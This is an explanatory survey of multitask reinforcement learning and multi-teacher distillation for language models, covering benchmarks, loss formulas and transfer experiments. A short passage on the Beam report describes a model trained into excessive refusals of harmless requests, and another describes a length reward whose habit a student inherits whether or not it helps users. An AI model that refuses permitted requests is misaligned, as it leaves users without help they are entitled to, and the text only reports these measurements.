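Lin and colleagues measure "backtracking" using the log-probabilities of individual tokens, the word fragments a language model writes. Suppose one update lowers a token's log-probability from −2.0 to −2.3, and the next raises it to −2.1. The second update has reversed two-thirds of the first. They multiply each fall by the rise that follows it, here 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and average over tokens.

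To test the measure, they gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and checked how much the second update damaged mathematics. Across 32 repetitions with different prompts, backtracking correlated with the damage at 0.40, while cosines for the whole network and for its modules correlated at −0.19 and −0.22. The 95% interval for the backtracking correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so the link could be quite weak.

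Their training method, OSOL, gives one domain more weight at each step. It also discourages the model from raising the probability of that domain's tokens if the previous update lowered it. They compared it with other methods on four domains, using Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The first five columns of scores are for the 8B model, and all scores are percentages.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Chat | 8B average | 30B average |
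|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.3 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 42.8 |
| GRPO | 29.1 | 21.2 | 27.3 | 62.8 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with a small KL penalty | 27.5 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 68.0 | 37.0 | 43.1 |
| Modular Gradient Surgery | 29.5 | 8.8 | 28.3 | 64.0 | 32.7 | 45.6 |
| OSOL | 31.1 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 67.2 | 37.4 | 48.2 |

On the 8B model, Modular Gradient Surgery did worse overall than plain GRPO, entirely because of code, a domain Cai and colleagues did not train on. In the three domains they did train on, it beat GRPO by small margins, which is consistent with their results. On the 30B model, it also beat GRPO on code, scoring 38.6% to GRPO's 26.0%.

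OSOL clearly led on the 30B model. On the 8B model it was only 0.35 points ahead of GRPO with a light KL penalty, a much simpler change. OSOL's performance also depends heavily on its settings. When Lin and colleagues weighted all domains equally but kept the token correction, the 8B model's average fell to 18.2%, below its score before any reinforcement learning.

Plain GRPO on the mixed data also lowered the 30B model's code score, from 33.1% to 26.0%. By contrast, mixed reinforcement learning raised code scores slightly at both model sizes in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Their mixture had no chat or instruction-following data, so those domains seem the most likely cause of the 30B model's drop, but neither paper tests this by removing one domain at a time from that model's mixture.

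## Training specialists first and distilling them into one model

Developers can avoid much of the interference in joint training by keeping the domains separate at first. They make several copies of one base model, train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own domain, and then train a single student model to imitate all the copies. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), where "on-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the language models trained this way.

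This method follows the same outline as the early Atari work, which also copied finished experts into one network, but the practical case for it has changed. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, explains that automatic graders for different domains differ widely in speed and in how much their rewards vary. Mixing them in one run also means that a failure in one domain can disrupt the others.

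### The training procedure

*Intern-Med* (2026), which applies the method to medical reasoning, gives the loss as

L(θ) = E_{x, y∼π_θ} [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(·|x,y_{<t}) ‖ π_{k(x)}(·|x,y_{<t}) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer that the student π_θ writes, |y| is its length in tokens, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. The function k(x) picks the specialist for the prompt's domain, a step known as teacher routing.

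1. Take one model that can already follow instructions and copy it once per domain.
2. Train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own domain, then freeze it.
3. Create the student, usually from the same starting model.
4. Draw prompts from all the domains and let the student answer them.
5. Pass each answer to the specialist for its domain. The specialist writes nothing itself. At every position, it computes the probability it would have given to the student's token, or to every token in the vocabulary.
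6. Update the student to reduce the KL divergence, treating the answers as fixed.
7. Return to step 4 with the updated student.

Many developers use only the probability of the token that the student actually wrote. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, define the advantage of that token as

A_t = ln π_k(y_t|x,y_{<t}) − ln π_θ(y_t|x,y_{<t})

If the student gave a token probability 0.3 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.79. Averaged over the tokens the student might have written, the advantage equals minus the KL divergence in the loss. Because each token gets its own advantage, a 2,000-token answer provides 2,000 pieces of feedback, whereas GRPO with a reward for the final answer gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

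### How it differs from Distral

| | Distral | Multi-teacher on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for single tasks | Keep learning | Finish learning first and stay frozen |
| Direction of influence | Both ways | From specialists to student |
| Source of the behaviour | The task policies | The student |
| KL divergence used to fit the common policy | KL(task policy‖shared policy) | KL(student‖specialist) |
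| Task information | The shared policy receives no task label | The student reads the prompt |
| Reward during distillation | Yes | Usually none |

In Distral, what is learned in one domain can help exploration in another, but specialists that are trained separately and then frozen as teachers can't help each other this way. However, separate training prevents the specialists from all converging on the solution to the easiest task, and it lets a team retrain one specialist without changing the others.

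Because the student produces the answers, it gets feedback on its own mistakes, an advantage Actor-Mimic also had over copying recorded play. The prompt matters at least as much, because the student can use it to behave like the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem and like the chat specialist in a chat, whereas Distral's shared policy has to average over tasks.

These structural similarities and differences don't show that one method descends from the other. Li and colleagues trace the newer method to earlier work on distilling language models, as do Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *Branch and Consolidate*. Neither paper cites Distral.

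### What each order of the KL divergence keeps

Suppose the specialists together answer a certain kind of question in prose 49.5% of the time, in a table 49.5% of the time, and in a garbled mixture of the two 1% of the time. Suppose also that the student's network is too limited to match these proportions, and can only answer in prose 98% of the time and in each of the other two forms 1% of the time, or use all three equally often.

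| Student | KL(specialists‖student), as in Distral | KL(student‖specialists), as in MOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly prose | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Equal thirds | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Distral's order favours the student that covers everything. It weights each kind of answer by how often the specialists give it, so a student that almost never writes tables incurs a penalty of 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01) = 1.93. The opposite order weights each kind by how often the student gives it. Leaving out tables then adds almost nothing to the penalty, but garbling a third of the answers adds 0.333 × ln(0.333/0.01) = 1.17, so this order favours the mostly-prose student. Researchers call the first order mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

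The contrast between the two orders of the divergence depends on the student's limits. If each prompt has one specialist and the student is flexible enough, both orders reach zero at the same point, when the student matches the specialist exactly. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, note that recent work questions the usual account and looks instead at how the two orders differ early in training. In their comparison, the mode-seeking order did at least as well as the alternatives.

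When two specialists supervise the same prompts, even a perfectly flexible student learns the average of their distributions if the KL divergence takes its arguments in Distral's order, and their renormalised geometric mean if the order is reversed. If one specialist gives a token probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001, the student gives it 0.45 in the first case and about 0.09 in the second.

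### Motif 3 and Beam

Motif Technologies trained seven specialists for Motif 3, covering tool use, professional work, software engineering, long documents (including when to decline to answer), mathematics, code and science, and chat. Six were trained with GRPO, and the software-engineering specialist was trained by supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions. The student model then generated 512 answers per batch, one per prompt, and learned only from the specialists' probabilities for the tokens it had generated.

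The student never receives the rewards used to train its teachers, but it can pick up the side effects of those rewards. For example, during the chat specialist's training, a Korean answer that passed the quality check earned a reward of 1.5 if it was between 512 and 1,023 tokens long and 0.5 if it was under 256. A student that matches this specialist will tend to prefer the same length, whether or not it helps the user.

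*Motif 3* compares the finished model mainly with other companies' models. The model scored 74.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, almost level with the best model listed. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it scored 40.6, against 53.5 for the best. These comparisons don't measure how much of each specialist's skill the finished model kept.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, compares the student with its teachers. The student, Beam, has 501 billion parameters. Its two teachers are an agentic expert for reasoning and computer work and an alignment expert for conversation, helpfulness and safety. Prompts about code, mathematics and search always go to the agentic expert, and prompts about safety always go to the alignment expert. For instruction following and long documents, each expert is equally likely to supervise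 an answer. Reflection first fine-tuned Beam on both experts' data, including answers the experts wrote, but this alone did not recover their performance.

| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
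| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The student matched or beat the relevant expert on most tests, with its clearest loss on DeepSWE. Reflection also checked for what it calls "split-braining", where the student switches between its teachers' habits according to the style of the prompt instead of combining their skills. Embedding hard reasoning problems in conversational prompts did not significantly reduce performance. But models sometimes did not respond to small changes in the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. Some of the agentic expert's habits seem to have carried over to other kinds of prompts.

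Distillation also changed safety behaviour. Reinforcement learning had raised the alignment expert's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the fine-tuned model, and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then removed much of the expert's excessive caution, raising compliance with harmless requests by 9.9%, but it also removed some of the caution Reflection wanted, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4%.

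### When one specialist dominates the feedback

Routing selects the specialist that supervises each answer but doesn't control how strongly that specialist's feedback moves the student, and Li and colleagues found in September 2026 that this can worsen the result. At each of three Qwen3.5 model sizes (9, 4 and 2 billion parameters), they trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, then distilled them into a student of the same size. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, two per domain.

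| Model | 9B | 4B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Student of the best single specialist | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Student of all three | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Student of all three, feedback rescaled | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the specialists' answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |
| Merged weights (task arithmetic) | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |

Without rescaling, learning from three specialists was no better than learning from the best one. Mathematics performance suffered most. At 4B parameters, the mathematics specialist had raised the mathematics score from 52.2 to 54.2, but the student distilled from all three specialists scored only 50.2.

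The advantages from the instruction-following specialist were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as those in the whole batch, while the mathematics advantages were about half as spread out. Instruction-following answers are short and made up about 1% of the tokens, but they accounted for 94% of the combined gradient when the 4B student began training. This was partly because the loss gave each answer the same weight regardless of length.

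Li and colleagues' remedy, domain-normalised feedback, multiplies every advantage in domain d by

w_d = σ_all/σ_d, limited to between 0.25 and 4,

where σ_d is the standard deviation of that domain's advantages in the current batch and σ_all is the figure for all domains together. If a domain's advantages are three times as spread out as the batch, they shrink to a third. If they are half as spread out, they double. Multiplying by a positive number never turns encouragement of a token into discouragement. PopArt rescales returns in much the same way.

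Rescaling raised the 4B student's mathematics score to 54.0, close to the specialist's. Most of the improvement over ordinary distillation came from reducing instruction-following feedback. At 4B, cutting it to a quarter and changing nothing else gave a gain of 1.79 points, compared with 2.24 for the full method. Doubling only the mathematics feedback gave 1.20. The full method's improvement over ordinary distillation was consistent across model sizes and random seeds. Its lead over the best single-teacher student was smaller, and in some comparisons could be due to chance.

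### Starting from merged weights

The last row of that table comes from a method that needs no training after the specialists are ready. Task arithmetic adds each specialist's parameter changes to the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ_k α_k (θ_k − θ_base)

Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks can destroy what they have learned, as in the earlier example where two identical policies averaged to a coin flip. Averaging is more likely to work for specialists that branch from the same model, because their parameters usually stay close enough to combine.

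A merged model can also be the starting point for distillation. Chang and colleagues tested this with five specialists that work with images and text, on tasks ranging from science problems to finding buttons on a screen. They dropped some of the specialists' parameter changes at random, scaled up the rest, and merged the specialists with equal weights. Before distillation, the merged model averaged 67.6, compared with 58.1 for the base model. After 50 updates, the student that started from the merged model reached 69.8, and the one that started from the base model reached 66.5. Using the best specialist in each domain would give 70.9.

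The student's starting point matters partly because a specialist gives less useful feedback on text it would never have written. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) identifies this problem and repeats the merging during distillation to keep the student close to the specialists.

Liang and colleagues tested a harder case, with six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model through extensive fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. They measured recovery, the share of the specialists' average improvement that the student regained. Their method starts from an equal average of the student's and specialists' parameters and trains on prompts that a specialist solves but the original student doesn't. This recovered 91.3%, against 30.0% for ordinary multi-teacher distillation and 79.8% for their implementation of the iterative merging method. The table shows the results of changing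 one part of their method at a time.

| Change to the method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the unmerged student | 71.4% |
| Remove the self-teacher | 60.8% |
| Use only the probability of the student's token | 72.6% |
| Rescale each domain's loss by its spread | 78.8% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7% |

The self-teacher is a frozen copy of the merged starting model. It supervises the student on a separate set of prompts that the original student could already solve, and has the same weight in the loss as each specialist. It limits forgetting by keeping the student near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The KL divergence from the starting model levelled off at about 0.12 with the self-teacher, but rose past 0.3 and was still climbing without it. According to Liang and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses an earlier version of the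 student as a teacher, for areas that no specialist covers.

These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists averaged only 3.6 benchmark points more than the original student, so removing the self-teacher lowered the score by about 1.1 points.

Rescaling by spread helped Li and colleagues but hurt Liang and colleagues, whose loss has no advantages to rescale. They instead applied the multiplier to each domain's whole loss, having already given each domain equal weight. The effect of using only the student's own token also seems to depend on how much the student differs from its teachers. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes this shortcut's success to the student already having basic skills in all four of its domains, and so differing little from its teachers.

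After consolidation, the student still lagged behind the specialist in general reasoning. Liang and colleagues merged that specialist's parameters into the student again and trained it for ten more updates, using frozen copies of the earlier student to supervise most other domains. This raised recovery to 97.0% and took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 550 for the main stage.

### Cheaper alternatives

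Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers beat every form of multi-teacher distillation in Li and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues trained the two kinds of model under different conditions, but Xie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a more controlled comparison, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers performed almost the same as on-policy distillation on the specialists' domains. On-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many training GPU-hours on a mixture of mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks, and 23.1 times as many on a set of three agent tasks.

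For the 8-billion-parameter model, merging weights recovered about 99% of the best specialists' gains in both settings. Training a single model by reinforcement learning on all the domains at once recovered 102% and 100%, so training separate specialists did not improve accuracy at this size. On-policy distillation preserved more of the model's abilities in other areas. In the mixed setting, the average score outside the training domains fell by 0.8 points after on-policy distillation, compared with 3.0 after fine-tuning.

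In Liang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, offline methods recovered no more than about 24% of the gains. Their specialists had moved further from the student, which probably explains part of the difference. But they gave the offline methods the same learning rate as their own method, and Xie and colleagues found cases where offline methods needed a rate about five times higher. On-policy distillation may well be worthwhile for specialists that have moved far from the student, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

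### Distilling after training for unseen environments

Distillation can also improve a policy in environments where it has never trained, even with a single teacher. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had finished training on a fixed set of environments. They distilled it several times into newly initialised networks and averaged the networks' outputs to form an ensemble. Under certain assumptions, they prove that, with high probability, the ensemble's return J in the held-out environments satisfies

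J* − J ≤ L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))] × (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

J* is the best possible return, N is the number of students, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. L_R, L_T and L_π limit how sharply the rewards, the dynamics and the student's actions can change when the situation changes slightly. κ is the greatest possible distance between a held-out environment and the nearest training environment.

The proof has three steps. First, the loss in return is at most a constant times the distance between the student's actions and the best ones, averaged over the situations that the best policy visits. Second, an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained on a situation and its rotated copies, acts identically in all of them, and its actions under other rotations differ by at most a constant times κ. Third, a finite ensemble of N networks adds a random error that shrinks as 1/√N.

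In the simplest experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target from a shoulder position somewhere on a circle around the target. With four evenly spaced training positions, no test position is more than 45 degrees from the nearest one, which gives κ = 2 sin(22.5°) = 0.77. The test returns below are for a single student, which scored about 1.17 in training.

| Training positions | κ | Test return |
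|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.11 |

With four training positions, an ensemble of ten students raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.86, and an ensemble of 100 raised it to 0.98. In the bound, a larger ensemble shrinks only the second term, so it can't make up for environments that are missing from training.

More varied data from the same environments also helped. In a version where the arm's starting pose varied too, adding recordings from random poses raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.49. In Four Rooms, a grid world that breaks most of the proof's assumptions, the original agent scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in new layouts. An ensemble of ten students, distilled on recordings from more varied starting points, did significantly better in new layouts than the original agent. Collecting the recordings took about 12% as many environment steps as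 training the teacher.

The bound's assumptions are strict. With γ = 0.95, for example, L_T(1 + L_π) must be below about 1.05, so the bound applies only if small disturbances barely grow from one step to the next. The experiments are better evidence that the method works in practice, but neither the experiments nor the bound covers several teachers or language models.

For Distral, "robust" meant that training was reliable across settings and random seeds. Weltevrede and colleagues instead use it for performance in held-out environments. They assume that the best action stays the same when the environment is transformed, for example by rotation, and that the teacher is optimal in the training environments, though it may behave badly elsewhere. The mouse that always ran to the upper right corner could be optimal in training, since the cheese was always there. Students distilled from it on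 those mazes would not learn to prefer the cheese to the corner, and averaging a hundred of them would not fix this, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

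## Measuring transfer to other tasks

Whether transfer counts as good depends on the measure. Suppose an agent trained on one task starts learning another, while a control agent learns the new task from scratch. The control scores 0.10 before any training, reaches 0.60 after 10 million steps and levels off at 0.80. The pretrained agent starts higher, at 0.30, and reaches 0.60 sooner, after 4 million steps, but levels off lower, at 0.75. Its score on the old task also falls from 0.90 to 0.70 as it learns the new one.

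| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial advantage, or jumpstart | The two agents' scores before training on the new task | 0.20 higher |
| Final performance | Their scores once both have levelled off | 0.05 lower |
| Time to threshold | Steps each needs to reach a chosen score, here 0.60 | 6 million fewer |
| Loss on old tasks, or forgetting | The old task's score before and after the new training | 0.20 lower |
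| Zero-shot score | None; it is the pretrained agent's score without practice | 0.30 |

The time to threshold depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The pretrained agent would never reach a threshold of 0.78. The survey by Zhu and colleagues also lists the transfer ratio, which is final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it, and is 0.94 here.

Researchers must also choose whether to count the training on the old task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores that training, from strong transfer, which includes it. If the old task took 8 million steps, the pretrained agent needs 12 million in total to reach 0.60, while the control needs 10 million. If the same pretrained agent is used for two such new tasks, the totals are 16 million and 20 million, so pretraining saves 4 million steps.

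### Equal data or equal compute

The natural control for a model trained on several tasks at once is a set of models trained separately. This comparison requires deciding how much training each separate model should get.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. Training five specialists for 400 steps each and distilling them into one student took about 17,200 GPU-hours. Training a single model on the mixed data for 1,000 steps took about 10,100, or 58.3% as many. The two models scored almost the same, averaging 61.6 and 61.2 on nine benchmarks.

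By that comparison, mixing the domains saves compute but doesn't improve the model. When the specialists instead got 200 steps each, so that both approaches used 1,000 steps in total, mixed training scored an average of 4.15 points higher.

Mixed training looked worse in the mathematics and chat experiments by Cai and colleagues, where the mixed model scored below the best specialist in each domain even though it trained for as many steps as the sequential runs. The result probably depends on the choice of domains as well as the baseline, since *To Mix or To Merge* used only tasks with automatically checkable answers and found little interference between them.

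A team with a fixed compute budget should compare methods at equal compute. If good training tasks are scarce, equal data per task is the better comparison. A comparison with only the untrained model is the least informative, because almost any training on a task will beat it.

### A transfer matrix for language-model agents

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured zero-shot transfer between five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld sets household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world where the agent finds and moves objects.

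The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, using GRPO, and tested each model in all five. The resulting transfer matrix has a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. The scores below are for the 7B model, averaged over eight attempts at each test task. The last column shows the average change from the starting model in the four environments where the agent did not train.

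| Trained on | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 | – |
| ALFWorld | 92.00 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 47.07 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 38.30 | +6.65 |
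| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 86.50 | +4.75 |

To recompute the BabyAI row, subtract the starting model's score in each of the other four environments:

- WebShop: 10.25 − 28.59 = −18.34
- SearchQA: 29.41 − 31.19 = −1.78
- TextCraft: 39.25 − 33.63 = +5.62
- ALFWorld: 28.13 − 26.56 = +1.57

These add up to −12.93, and dividing by four gives −3.23. Recalculating the averages is useful because the published ones contain at least one error. For the 3B agent trained on SearchQA, the paper reports an overall gain of 4.56 points, but the scores in that row give 7.37.

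The held-out gain, averaged over the five training environments, was 3.44 points for the 7B model and 3.32 for the 3B model. The average gains in the training environments were 41.5 and 50.7 points, respectively. Most of what the agents learned therefore did not raise their scores elsewhere.

The small average gain is uneven across tasks. Training on other tasks raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by an average of 10.6 points, which accounts for over 60% of the total held-out gain. Scores on SearchQA hardly changed on average, and those on ALFWorld fell by 1.4 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft need little background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA require actions in a strict format and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

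The smaller differences may not be reliable, because the matrix has no error bars and BabyAI has only 90 test tasks, so each task is worth 1.1 points.

Transfer within an environment was far stronger. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. A paper that tested only on new tasks from the training environment would make reinforcement learning seem to generalise much better.

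Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, the clearest successful transfer between environments. In an example from the paper, the starting model pastes the shopper's whole request into the search bar and gets irrelevant products. The agent trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and picks the right item from the results. Both environments involve searching, so the gain plausibly comes from a shared skill.

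Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, saw the opposite trend in preliminary experiments, where scores in unseen environments fell as training went on. For their main study, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The model initially had almost no success in two of the four, so they first gave it some practice in those two. An agent with such practice has more to forget, which may explain part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues.

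### Diagnosing a harmful case

Training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list, reasoned less well over long tasks, and then failed to produce valid actions in other environments.

The drop itself is probably not a fluke. The researchers also gave BabyAI training to agents that had already trained on another task, and their WebShop scores fell by 2.7 points for agents trained first on SearchQA, 15.3 for TextCraft and 8.6 for ALFWorld.

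It is less certain that dependence on a list of valid actions explains this, because TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list valid actions either, yet the same 7B agent improved slightly on both. The 3B model trained on BabyAI nearly doubled its WebShop score, from 15.30 to 28.36, and its ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.19 to 4.50. If dependence on the list is the cause, something else must determine which tasks the agent gets worse at.

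An experiment could test this by training several agents on BabyAI with the list and several without it, keeping the tasks and the amount of training the same. The second group would also have to lose BabyAI's action for requesting the list. The experiment would then test both groups on WebShop, once normally and once with a list of valid actions added. If dependence is the cause, the agents trained without the list should lose much less on normal WebShop, and adding a list should restore most of the score of the agents trained with one. If both groups do equally badly, something else is the cause.

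BabyAI may instead teach agents to be brief. Training the 3B model on its easier tasks cut the average episode from 10.76 turns to 4.19 and from 625 tokens to 161. Brevity could hurt performance in a shop with long pages and several requirements to check, so the experiment should also record how much the agents write.

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a different feature, the amount of information in each observation. They had noticed that agents transferred better when their training environment had more of it, but the environments also differed in many other ways. So they added small amounts of irrelevant text to the observations during training and left the tasks unchanged. Performance in unseen environments consistently improved, which is much better evidence of a cause than the original correlation.

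### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments in succession, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Forgetting was mild. The score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during the second stage. The largest fall was on TextCraft, from 80.88 to 71.63 after training on SearchQA. An agent trained on WebShop and then on BabyAI scored 86.38 on WebShop, compared with 86.50 before the second stage.

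They also conclude that sequential training matches or beats single-environment training in the second environment, but the final second-stage score was higher than that of an agent trained only in that environment in just 5 of the 20 runs, and it was 2.3 points lower on average. The best case was TextCraft after BabyAI (86.00 compared with 80.88), and the worst was BabyAI after ALFWorld (75.59 compared with 88.79).

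Training order made a large difference in environments where the agent had not trained. The table compares training on BabyAI before SearchQA with the reverse order.

| Training order | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.59 | 33.63 | 26.56 |
| BabyAI, then SearchQA | 33.71 | 40.63 | 24.06 |
| SearchQA, then BabyAI | 44.36 | 25.00 | 14.06 |

Starting with BabyAI was better by 15.63 points on TextCraft and 10.00 points on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to a progression from an easy environment with plenty of feedback to a harder one with little. But the same order was worse by 10.65 points on WebShop, so an easy-to-hard progression can't be the whole explanation.

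Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, one after another or on a random mixture. The final scores were similar, although the longer sequences caused more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA. The order of the environments hardly affected the final scores, but this finding is tentative because they tested only a few of the 120 possible orders.

### The same tasks in text and in images

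Whether mixed training appears to hurt performance can depend on how the agent perceives the environment. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built two versions of six puzzle environments, one with text observations and one with images, keeping the rules and task logic the same. For each version, they trained one model per environment and another on all six, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

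In the text version, the separate models averaged 70.4% in their own environments and the mixed model averaged 69.5%, a relative drop of 1.3%. In the image version, the averages were 48.4% and 43.2%, a relative drop of 10.7%. Gradients from different environments also conflicted more in the image version.

Every run used 7,680 training samples in total, so the mixed model had about a sixth as many samples from each environment as the model that specialised in it. Some of its deficit could come from less training on each environment rather than from interference. This limitation applied to both versions, so comparing their drops is more informative than looking at either alone. However, learning from images may require more samples.

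In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave each environment 256 samples however many environments they used, so adding environments no longer reduced the practice in each one. Success in the training environments still fell, from 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160. Too little practice per environment therefore can't fully explain why larger mixtures do worse.

The mixed model scored almost twice as high on the image version as the untrained model, which averaged 22.1%. Mixed training would seem a clear success if that were the only baseline.

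### Tasks that an average hides

The 10.7% drop is an average over very uneven losses. On a small version of sudoku, the mixed model scored 59.1%, compared with 72.9% for the model trained only on sudoku. This 13.8-point loss is about 45% of the total across the six environments. Losses in the other five ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 points.

Averages can hide failures during training as well as in reports. The standard multitask objective is an average, so a small improvement counts equally on any task. If one task is hard, the agent gets little return from practising it and may never learn it.

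Corrado and colleagues respond by changing how often the agent practises each task. Their method, DRATS (distributionally robust adaptive task sampling), gives each task *i* a target return J_i^ref and measures how far the agent falls short:

g_i = max(J_i^ref − J_i, 0)

In practice they rescale this gap so that 1 corresponds to random play and 0 to the target. The aim is to make the largest gap as small as possible. Practising only the worst task would be unstable, because the worst task keeps changing, and the agent would lose track of its performance on the others. DRATS therefore penalises the sampling probabilities for moving away from equal practice, using a KL divergence with weight 1/η. The best probabilities are then

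q_i = exp(ηg_i) / Σ_j exp(ηg_j)

This formula has the same form as the one for Distral's best task policy at α = 1, with tasks in place of actions, gaps in place of action values and equal practice in place of the shared policy. For three tasks with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and η = 2, the probabilities are 16%, 19% and 65%. A smaller η brings them closer to a third each, and a larger η concentrates practice on the third task. The algorithm moves gradually towards these probabilities and sets a minimum probability for every task.

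Of the methods tested on six simulated bodies, only DRATS learned to control both Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest. It devoted 40–70% of practice to Ant for the first 50 million steps, while the other methods devoted about 30% for most of training and made no progress on Ant. DRATS also had the highest average return on the robot-arm benchmarks MT10 and MT50, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks.

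Two of the rival methods failed because of how they chose training tasks. One favoured tasks where the agent's return was changing fastest, so it neglected Humanoid, where early progress was slow. The other trained the agent on the hardest unsolved tasks but dropped each one as soon as the agent had solved it. Performance on that task then collapsed, and the agent had to learn it again.

Corrado and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of DRATS depends on transfer. They trained agents on four grid mazes, once with a shared network and once with a separate network for each maze, which rules out transfer. Every method learned faster with the shared network, so transfer was positive. DRATS was the fastest in both cases.

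DRATS needs a suitable target return for each task. The researchers usually estimate it from the best return so far, which can be too low early in training and make a task look nearly solved when it isn't. If the target is unreachable, the gap between the return and the target stays large and the task keeps getting practice. The researchers prove that the worst gap, averaged over training, approaches the best achievable value, but the proof assumes a learner with a performance guarantee that neural networks don't generally have. DRATS also addresses only the worst of the training tasks, and performance on a new task could be worse than on any of them.

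### A guarantee for unseen tasks

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee on how likely a finished policy is to do well on its next task. The guarantee works for any policy, however it was trained.

In the simplest example, an agent has to move five squares to the right, and on each step it may slip and fail with probability p. Each value of p is a different task, and the agent's true performance on a task is its chance of success, (1 − p)⁵, which is at least 60% if p is below about 0.097. The evaluator knows neither the success rates nor how often each value of p occurs. Uncertainty comes both from sampling a limited number of tasks and from observing a limited number of attempts at each.

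The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the required performance B and the acceptable probability δ that the guarantee is wrong. Here B is 0.6 and δ is 0.01.
2. Draw n new tasks at random and let the policy attempt each one m times. The example uses 250 tasks and 1,000 attempts.
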